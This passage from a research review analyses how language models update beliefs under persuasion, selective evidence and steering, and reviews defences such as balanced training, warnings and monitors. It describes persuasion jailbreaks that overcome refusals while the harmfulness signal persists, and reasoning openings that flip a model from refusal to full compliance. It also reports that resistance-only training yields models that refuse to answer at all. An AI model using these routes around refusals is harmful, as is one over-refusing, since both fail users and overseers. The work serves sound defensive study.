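Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples and γ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent 1−α, with α between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. If the model treated the examples as independent and equally strong, α would be 0. The last term represents steering, with strength m and effect a. Steering adds the same amount however many examples there are, so the paper treats it as a change in the model's prior.

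The table uses the invented values b = −12, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. In the last column, steering adds 3 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | Under 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 16 | −6 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 36 | −3 | 5% | 50% |
| 49 | −1.5 | 18% | 82% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 81 | 1.5 | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 3 | 95% | Over 99% |

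After 16 examples, the log-odds are already halfway to zero, but the probability of the new behaviour is still only 0.25%. Most of the visible change comes between 36 and 81 examples, so someone who watched only the model's answers would get little warning of the switch. Steering towards the behaviour reduces the number of examples needed for a 50% probability from 64 to 36, and equally strong steering against it would increase the number to 100.

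The formula's predictions correlated closely with the models' behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with average correlations of 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the number of examples at which the behaviour would switch, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97, respectively. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B followed the same pattern but needed only a few examples to start matching the trait. However, the formula describes averages over many contexts, so it can't predict when the behaviour will switch in a particular conversation. It also fails under very strong steering, which pushes the answers towards chance.

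These results don't show that refusals follow beliefs. The experiment used yes-or-no questions, not requests for harmful help. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the probability of a behaviour equals the model's belief in the matching trait, so their formula could not detect a model that changed its behaviour without changing its belief. Because all the examples favoured the new behaviour, the experiment also can't reveal asymmetric updating.

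An S-shaped curve might also come from copying patterns in the context. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan et al., 2026) tested this by showing Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words produced by moving around two hidden networks, a grid and a ring. When the sequences were mixed, the model's internal activity represented the two layouts separately, whereas simple copying should have blended them. Transplanting activity from a context about one network into a context about the other also made the model favour connections that the second context had not shown. Other results suggested that copying still played a part, so the paper concluded that both mechanisms were at work. An S-curve in a jailbreak could likewise reflect either mechanism or both.

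### Changed positions and changed decisions

Geng and colleagues ran debates that come closer to real refusals. For each pair of models, they chose 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries that one model would answer and the other would refuse. Besides two-sided debates, they ran conversations in which only one model tried to persuade the other, by appealing to facts, values, social norms, empathy or the views of respected people.

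Stated positions and behaviour also diverged in these conversations, as they had in the debates. Depending on the method of persuasion, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 61% to 73% of cases but its behaviour in only 40% to 44%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often than its stated position under every method. Across these two models, the method significantly affected stated positions but had no detectable effect on behaviour. Stated positions changed in the early rounds, while changes in behaviour kept growing over ten rounds. A sender who stops as soon as the assistant agrees might therefore stop before its behaviour changes.

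Geng and colleagues measured behaviour indirectly, though. In their example of these conversations, the model says what it would decide, and another model judges which side that decision supports. Their main figures also combine moral dilemmas with safety queries, and models already disagreed on those queries. Refusals of clearly harmful requests may be much harder to shift. DuET-PD's safety test was also indirect, since models only had to pick the safe answer from a list.

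Even the changes in stated positions may have depended more on the general outlook of a long text than on its specific evidence. In a follow-up to the reading experiments, Geng and colleagues removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each of ten political questions. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its positions after reading the shortened conservative texts, the same share as with the full texts.

### Refusal without a matching belief

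A developer may want some refusals to be fixed rules, because an assistant usually can't check what a user says and an attacker can keep trying new arguments. If each bad argument independently had a 1% chance of convincing the model, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Refusing regardless of the argument avoids this risk, but it also means refusing some honest users.

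A refusal that survives rewording is weak evidence of a fixed rule. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewriting unsafe requests to resemble ones that models turn down for other reasons, such as missing details, produced no measurable change. The paper suggests this is because a model refuses any request it recognises as harmful, however it is phrased. A fixed rule would explain that, but so would a decision based on a belief that the rewording didn't change.

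Refusals can also depend on wording that carries almost no evidence. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they reply. For one request, they made a small DeepSeek model start its reasoning with different sentences that meant nearly the same thing. Its average score, from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, was 0.98 with one opening and 0.00 with another. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a second model trained on the same teacher's outputs.

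The researchers selected requests whose outcome varied with the reasoning, so most refusals may be less fragile. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, also reached its decision more gradually, so later reasoning had more chance to affect the outcome.

Finally, a model may comply with a request while still representing it as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that at the end of the user's instruction, models' internal activity grouped requests by whether they were harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, it grouped them by whether the model would refuse. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept were still grouped with other harmful requests at the earlier point.

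This seems to hold for many jailbreaks that use persuasion. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the model's own harmfulness signal and tested it on prompts that had jailbroken the open model Qwen2. It flagged 75% of the persuasion prompts as harmful, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, flagged 17.8%. So in most of these cases, persuasion had overcome the refusal without removing the model's harmfulness signal.

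In a further test, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Strengthening the harmfulness signal changed the answer for a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal left it at "No". But in an example from the presentation by Zhao and colleagues, strengthening the refusal signal on a harmful request also produced "No", which in this test means harmless. The refusal signal seems to push models toward negative words whatever the question, so it may have little to do with whether the model represents the request as harmful.

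Other jailbreaks do make a request seem less harmful to the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B. Before the reply began, one had weakened only the refusal signal, one only the harmfulness signal, and one both. As the model wrote its harmful reply, the harmfulness signal was present in all three cases, though it was weaker after the attack that had suppressed both signals. An attack can therefore change how the model first assesses a request without changing how it assesses its own reply.

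Judging that a request is harmful also differs from holding a belief about the person making it. A model can recognise that information about lethal doses is dangerous and still give it to someone it takes for a nurse. Holmov and colleagues changed apparent intent, while Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness. A model that complies while its harmfulness signal stays intact may therefore still have changed its belief about the user.

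Written reasoning usually shows no such change just before a model complies. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled each sentence in 1,018 harmful or partly harmful reasoning records from four open models. They used separate labels for assuming the user had a good motive and for recognising the need to refuse but continuing anyway. In about 70% of the records that produced harmful content, the five sentences before that content began contained neither of these steps, nor any other justification or safety concern. However, these models had only limited safety training, so in many cases there may have been no refusal to overcome, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its decision.

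### An experiment to separate the accounts

An experiment could adapt the latitude task to requests that a model sometimes refuses. Each prompt would state whether an identity check had found the user to be a licensed pharmacist and how accurate the check was, from 50% to 90%. The rest of the wording would stay the same. A 50% accurate check is no better than chance, so any response to it would come from the wording or from misplaced trust. The researchers would record the model's internal belief about the user and its tendency to refuse, then repeat the test with that belief held fixed.

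| What drives the refusal | A more accurate favourable check | A worthless favourable check | Holding the belief fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about the user | Belief shifts and refusals fall | No change | Refusals stop responding to the check |
| A fixed rule | Belief shifts but refusals do not | No change | No change |
| Surface wording | Refusals do not depend on accuracy | Refusals may change | Refusals still respond to wording |

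The results could be mixed, since the same model might use judgement for minor risks but follow a fixed rule for severe ones. To measure the tendency to refuse, the researchers could use the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which adds up the probabilities of tokens that typically begin a refusal and converts the total to log-odds. That would put the tendency to refuse on the same scale as the evidence. For models that reason before answering, the researchers would need to sample full replies repeatedly instead, because whether the model refuses may not be settled until partway through its reasoning.

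To measure asymmetry, the experiment would need some requests that the model initially refuses and some that it initially answers. If the model overweights evidence against its current decision, favourable checks should have too much effect on the requests it refused, and unfavourable checks too much effect on those it answered. If its training has made it cautious, unfavourable checks might have too much effect on both.

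No one appears to have published a comparison of how much weight models give to arguments for complying and arguments for refusing. The closest evidence is a remark by Geng and colleagues that Claude 4 Sonnet often refused the safety queries, which made it more likely to convince the other model that a query might be harmful. They don't report how often arguments succeeded in each direction. If models give more weight to arguments for refusing, a sender could more easily make an assistant refuse a legitimate request than comply with a harmful one.

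## Defences based on correct updating

To update correctly on evidence from an interested party, a receiver has to allow for how that party chose it. This means comparing how likely the sender would be to show this text if the claim were true with how likely they would be to show it if the claim were false, rather than only adding up the strength of each fact in the text.

### Reading evidence that someone has selected

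Suppose a company has run ten independent tests of a product. Each test comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the product works and 0.3 if it doesn't. The company shows three favourable results if it has at least three, and otherwise shows nothing. An assistant starts at even odds that the product works and sees three favourable results.

If the assistant treats them as a fair sample, it multiplies their likelihood ratios:

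(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

and moves to 93%. But the company would have three favourable results to show 99.8% of the time if the product works and 61.7% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of what the assistant saw is therefore:

0.998 / 0.617 ≈ 1.6

and the correct posterior is 62%. If the company shows nothing, a correct updater should fall to about 0.4%, and its average belief stays at 50%. An assistant that reads the results naively and ignores silence ends up at 84% on average.

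In this example, ignoring the selection does more harm than overweighting the evidence:

| | Correct weight | Double weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for selection | 62% | 72% |
| Ignores selection | 93% | 99% |

The correct reading depends on how many tests the company ran:

| Tests run | Likelihood ratio of three favourable results | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 93% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 84% |
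| 10 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 20 | 1.04 | 51% |

An assistant rarely knows how many tests a company ran. If it initially thinks three and ten are equally likely, it should move to 68%, which is much closer to the figure for ten. A company that ran ten tests is far more likely to have three good results to show, so seeing three suggests that the company ran ten.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) studies a seller who can withhold information but cannot misreport it. Buyers in this game assume the worst about anything left out. To see why that can be correct, suppose the company can show as many of its ten results as it likes. A company with ten favourable results shows them all. A company with nine then does better by showing nine than by being mistaken for one with fewer, and the same reasoning applies to each smaller number. A company that shows only three must therefore have only three, and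 the other seven were unfavourable. The correct posterior is then about 3%.

The same three genuine results can therefore justify 93%, 62% or 3%, depending on what the sender could have shown. The sceptical reading fails when the receiver can't tell whether the sender has more to show, or when there is an innocent reason for leaving things out. An assistant that assumed everything missing from a web page was unfavourable would reject many honest short texts. Scepticism is better justified when the sender could easily provide the full record and refuses.

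### Resistance and openness to correction

Researchers have mostly tested defences that train or instruct a model to resist persuasion without attempting this calculation. These defences can easily go too far and make the model reject valid corrections too.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) made an early attempt to avoid this in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn, so that every conversation branched into a tree. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, and its score also included the points earned by all the replies that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, uses equal numbers of pairs that reward keeping a right answer and pairs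 that reward giving up a wrong one.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first column comes from a separate misinformation test, and the other two come from a test split evenly between false and true persuasion.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resistance only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
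| Acceptance only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Resistance-only training scored best on the misinformation test, but the model it produced accepted few corrections and kept no more of its right answers in the second test. This may be because some training runs produced models that refused to answer questions at all.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made a smaller model switch answers after balanced training. They could predict its switches with 96% accuracy using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. A model like this should resist implausible lies, but it may also reject true information that seems implausible, such as surprising news from after its training.

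Tan and colleagues tested a similar method, Holistic DPO, on Llama-3.1-8B. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Here the better replies, written by GPT-4o-mini, refuted misleading arguments and accepted correct ones. The researchers compared this with training on refutations alone and with prompting the model to be cautious and critical. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the model's accuracy against a sender who always disagrees with its first answer and tells the truth whenever that answer is wrong.

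| Questions and defence | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy against this sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, none | 96.7% | 98.7% | 63% |
| Exam, cautious prompt | 94.8% | 98.6% | 64% |
| Exam, refutations only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 43% |
| Exam, Holistic DPO | 73.5% | 89.4% | 66% |
| Safety, none | 94.2% | 71.7% | 24% |
| Safety, cautious prompt | 81.1% | 87.3% | 38% |
| Safety, refutations only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 90% |
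| Safety, Holistic DPO | 14.0% | 70.3% | 84% |

Holistic DPO worked much better on the safety questions than on the exam questions, where false arguments still overturned almost three-quarters of the model's right answers. The model answered only 38% of the exam questions correctly to begin with, so it often lacked the knowledge to tell a true correction from a false one, and training it to refute and concede does not supply that knowledge.

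On the safety questions, the model that accepted almost no corrections did best against this sender. Both kinds of training had raised initial accuracy from 72% to about 90%, leaving few wrong answers to correct. Which training works better depends on how often senders lie. If the sender only challenges wrong answers, Holistic DPO reaches 97% accuracy and refutation training 90%. If it only challenges right answers, the figures are 77% and 89%. A developer therefore can't choose the right degree of resistance without estimating how often the model is wrong and how often the people who contradict it are honest.

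The test questions came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, and the appeals were of the same kinds, so a persuader with unfamiliar tactics might do better against the trained model than these figures suggest.

### Instructions and training on past failures

Huang and colleagues collected cases in which false persuasion had made models give up correct answers. They trained each of six models on 400 such cases, tested it on 100 more, and compared the training with a prompt telling the model to stick to correct answers.

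| Model | Right answers kept, no defence | With prompt | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The prompt worked at least as well as training for three of the six models, and training barely helped the two Llama models. The differences between models may be partly due to the training method. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the others with QLoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights.

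These scores measure only resistance to false persuasion, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. GPT-4o-mini's 98.6% could mean that it recognises false claims, or that it rarely changes its answer, even when the correction is true. A fair test would also include true corrections, as the DuET-PD experiments did.

In the same experiments, asking models to rate their confidence usually made them give up right answers sooner. Qwen 2.5-72B became less resistant to every persuasion tactic on all three question sets. After training, the effect of ratings depended on the model. The trained Mistral model kept 79.3% of its right answers without ratings and 51.2% with them, whereas the smaller trained Llama model kept 11.5% without ratings and 30.5% with them. The trained GPT-4o-mini kept almost 99% either way. Huang and colleagues suggest that stating confidence may bring out hidden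 uncertainty, or that the extra task may interfere with holding on to an answer.

Confidence ratings could still be useful as a warning, because they tended to fall before the models changed their answers. Huang and colleagues recommend keeping this monitoring separate from generating replies. For example, a second copy of the model could rate the answer without the rating entering the conversation.

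Instructions to be open-minded have the opposite purpose but a similar drawback. In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave models a written belief about an ethical case, told them how open-minded to be, and then had them read an argument for the other side. Each case came from a set of debates with a winning and a losing argument. Instructions to be more open-minded made models more likely to give up the losing position after reading the winning argument, but also to give up the winning position after reading the losing one.

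Bilgin and colleagues describe belief change with a formula that multiplies the force of every argument by a single number for open-mindedness, so raising that number increases the effect of good and bad arguments alike. Instructing a model to be more or less resistant to arguments has the same limitation unless the model can also tell which arguments deserve more weight.

### Training towards the correct update

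Training could instead target the size of each update. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trained models to imitate a program that used Bayes' rule to infer users' preferences from the flights they chose. This worked better than training the models on the answers of an assistant that already knew the preferences, and the skill carried over to other kinds of recommendation. However, the simulated users had no reason to mislead the models, so the models got no practice at allowing for evidence selected to mislead them.

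Atwell and colleagues found that fine-tuning could bring models' stated probabilities closer to those given by Bayes' rule. But they judge each update by the model's own estimates of how strong the evidence is, so a model that trusts a dishonest source can still meet their standard perfectly.

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without some added text, such as a user's opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found that it reduced sycophancy. The training is appropriate only if the added text carries no information about the answer. This is true of an adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions, whose disagreement should not change the model's confidence. But if the adviser is right 70% of the time, a model that is 80% sure should fall to about 63% when the adviser disagrees,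 and consistency training would teach it to stay at 80%.

The latitude task could provide training targets for both agreement and disagreement. A developer could vary the adviser's accuracy, calculate the correct posterior each time, and train the model equally on both cases. This would address the asymmetry directly, but the model would still need to learn when to believe a stated accuracy.

### Warnings about the evidence

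Two other defences leave the model unchanged and add a warning to its input. Wan and colleagues designed one of them, Deceptive Intent Shielding, to counter fabricated evidence. A separate analyst model reads the claim and the evidence, explains how the evidence might affect people's beliefs, and writes a warning that goes before the evidence. The table shows how often two models correctly rejected the hardest false claims after three rounds of revision had made the evidence more convincing.

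| Model reading the evidence | No warning | GPT-4.1 as analyst | GPT-5 as analyst | Qwen2.5-72B as analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 64.4% | 47.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen-turbo with reasoning | 29.4% | 73.7% | 54.9% | 49.9% |

Both models had rejected about 95% of these claims when given no evidence, so the warnings undid only part of the damage. GPT-4.1 was the best analyst, but it had also written the fabricated evidence. A real defender usually doesn't know which model a sender used, so the results for the other two analysts are probably a better guide.

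This defence may often cast doubt on true claims. The analyst is told to give a warning whenever the evidence implies that the claim is true, so good evidence for a true claim would also trigger one. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, but this shows only that the model could tell whether evidence supported a claim. Their tests used only false claims, so they did not measure how often the defence would warn against true ones.

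If belief scores of 1 and 5 stand for 0% and 100%, GPT-4.1's warnings lowered GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims from 73% to 45%. A drop that large corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3 against a claim, which would be justified if GPT-4.1 issued warnings about three times as often for false claims as for true ones. If it warned equally often about both, GPT-5 should have ignored the warnings.

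Hu and colleagues tested Grounded Monitor, their defence against rumours built from true posts, on true claims as well as rumours. GPT-4.1-mini labels each post according to whether it proves the claim, only makes it more plausible, counts against it or is irrelevant. The monitor raises an alarm if no single post proves the claim but the posts clearly favour it overall. With seven posts, two more for the claim than against it would be enough. The model judging the claim then receives a warning that the posts only suggest it, and the extra option of answering "uncertain".

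With the monitor, four open models made the right decision 11 to 29 percentage points more often for posts with real names and 6 to 14 points more often for posts with fictional names. A decision was right if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour, so "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour.

There were 158 rumours and 80 true claims, so a model that accepted no claims would have been right 66.4% of the time. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the posts with fictional names, and each scored lower on those with real names. If a model had simply accepted a claim whenever GPT-4.1-mini found a post that proved it, it would have scored about 75% on either set. The models may therefore have improved mainly by accepting fewer claims. Some of the gain may also have come from the "uncertain" option, which they had only with the monitor.

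Up to 61% of the true claims could trigger the same warning as a rumour, because GPT-4.1-mini found no single post that proved them. The monitor does not check whether several posts together support a claim.

The monitor is better at recognising that someone has arranged the evidence. It raised an alarm for 91.1% of the series built to suggest a rumour and for 4.4% of random posts about the same events in chronological order. It also scores how strongly posts promote a claim, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.90 for rumours, 0.89 for true claims presented by the same method, and 0.09 for the random posts, so a high score indicates selection but is little help in judging whether a claim is true. A correct updater would respond to an alarm by allowing for selection, as with the ten tests, and looking for other evidence.

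Even then, most alarms could be false. If one series in a hundred were an attack and the rest resembled the random posts, only 17% of alarms would come from a real attack.

### Deliberate underreaction

A simpler defence might be for a developer to make an assistant give all evidence too little weight. The exploitation theorem from *The Perils of Overreaction* seems to support this, since an adversary who sets the stakes cannot profit from a receiver that underreacts to every message.

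The drawback of underweighting evidence is that an assistant corrects its mistakes more slowly. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure of a wrong answer and receives honest, independent reports against it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. It changes its answer after the third report if it updates correctly, but only after the fifth if it gives each report half its proper weight.

Half weight also may not be low enough. In the example with ten tests, an assistant that ignores selection but gives the three results half weight moves to 78%, when the correct figure is 62%. It still overreacts, so the theorem does not protect it. To avoid overreacting, it would have to give the results less than 0.19 of their apparent weight. At that weight, it would need more than five times as much honest evidence to move as far as it should. If the company had run twenty tests, the weight would have to be about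 0.014, which in practice means ignoring evidence.

Reducing only the weight of opposing evidence would correct the asymmetry more precisely. It would help a model like Gemma 3 12B, which overreacted to opposing advice in the latitude task. But most models in the DERELAB experiments were already too slow to revise an answer when a fact defeated it, and this change would make them slower. So a developer would have to measure the error in the setting where the assistant will be used.

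Underreaction makes more sense for an agent proposing a price than for an assistant answering a medical question. The agent helps set the stakes, as the theorem assumes, and delaying a purchase unnecessarily may do less harm than making a bad one. An assistant that discounts a correction may repeat its old answer, which can itself do harm.

### Checks that follow from the theory

Some errors in updating show up when a model sees the same evidence in different forms. A developer can look for them without knowing the correct posterior.

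If the evidence is independent, its order should not matter. The earlier hypothetical receiver starts 90% sure of A and gives double weight to evidence against its current answer. If it updated correctly, four opposing and three supporting items of equal strength should leave it 85% sure of A. The seven items can appear in 35 orders if items of the same kind are interchangeable, and the receiver ends up favouring B in 16 of them and A in 19. Checking five randomly chosen orders would produce conflicting answers about 93% of the time.

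A developer would also need to repeat the test with the order unchanged, because a model's answers may vary between runs anyway. Some evidence can't be shuffled, such as a reply that makes sense only after the message it answers. Order can also carry information, as when a later report corrects an earlier one.

Training can reduce models' sensitivity to answering order. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a large and a small Llama model discuss trivia questions and varied which one answered first. Before training, switching the order changed the pair's accuracy by 82% of the difference between the two models' accuracies when working alone. After balanced training of the large model, the figure was 18%.

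A model that passes this test may still update wrongly. For example, it could give all evidence twice the proper weight, or treat selected results as a fair sample, and reach the same belief whatever order the evidence came in.

A second check is to remove or merge repeated reports and see whether the answer changes. In the earlier example of five identical reports from a source that is right 60% of the time, merging them would lower the confidence of a receiver with correlation neglect from 88% to the correct 60%. Exact copies are easy to find, but reworded ones are harder to detect, and merging reports that are independent discards evidence.

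When a receiver can't tell whether reports are independent, it should usually stay close to the cautious figure. If there is an even chance that the five reports are copies, the correct posterior is 62%. Five independent reports of this quality would seldom all agree, so agreement makes copying more likely. For systems where several agents pass on summaries, Hu and colleagues propose recording which source supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. A later agent could then recognise when several conclusions rest on the same source.

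As a third check, a developer could ask a fresh copy of the model for a judgement without showing it the conversation. The developer would compare three answers: one based on the question alone, one based on the question and a plain list of the evidence, and one given at the end of the full conversation. Any difference between the first two comes from the evidence. If the list includes everything relevant, a difference between the last two suggests that repetition, timing or pressure had an effect.

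A fresh copy of the assistant that receives only the sender's evidence may be easier to sway than the original, because it cannot see the original's answer. In the latitude task, Gemma 3 12B gave in to opposing advice about twice as often when it could not see its first answer. Including the earlier answer restores some protection, but it also makes a wrong answer harder to correct. A fresh copy does not help if the sender selected the evidence, because it reads the same selection.

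### When the sender controls what the assistant learns

A sender can still influence a receiver who updates perfectly. The prosecutor gets convictions in 60% of cases from a judge who makes no errors in updating, and the company with ten tests can do something similar.

Suppose the assistant recommends the product whenever it is at least 60% sure that it works. If the company had to publish all ten results, the assistant would need at least six favourable ones and would recommend the product 45% of the time. The company raises this to 81% by showing three favourable results whenever it can. The assistant knows what the company is doing and correctly updates to 62% each time it sees them. But 38% of its recommendations are for products that do not work, up from 5% with full publication.

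A stricter threshold would help. If the threshold were 65%, the company would have to show four favourable results instead of three. It could do so 67% of the time, and 74% of the recommended products would work. A stricter threshold changes how the assistant acts rather than how it updates, and in other settings it could make the assistant reject good products whose makers have little evidence to show.

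Evidence that the company did not choose helps more. A favourable result from one more equally accurate test, run by an independent laboratory, would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3, compared with 1.6 for the company's three selected results combined. An unfavourable result would lower the assistant's belief from 62% to 41%, and the assistant would withdraw the recommendation.
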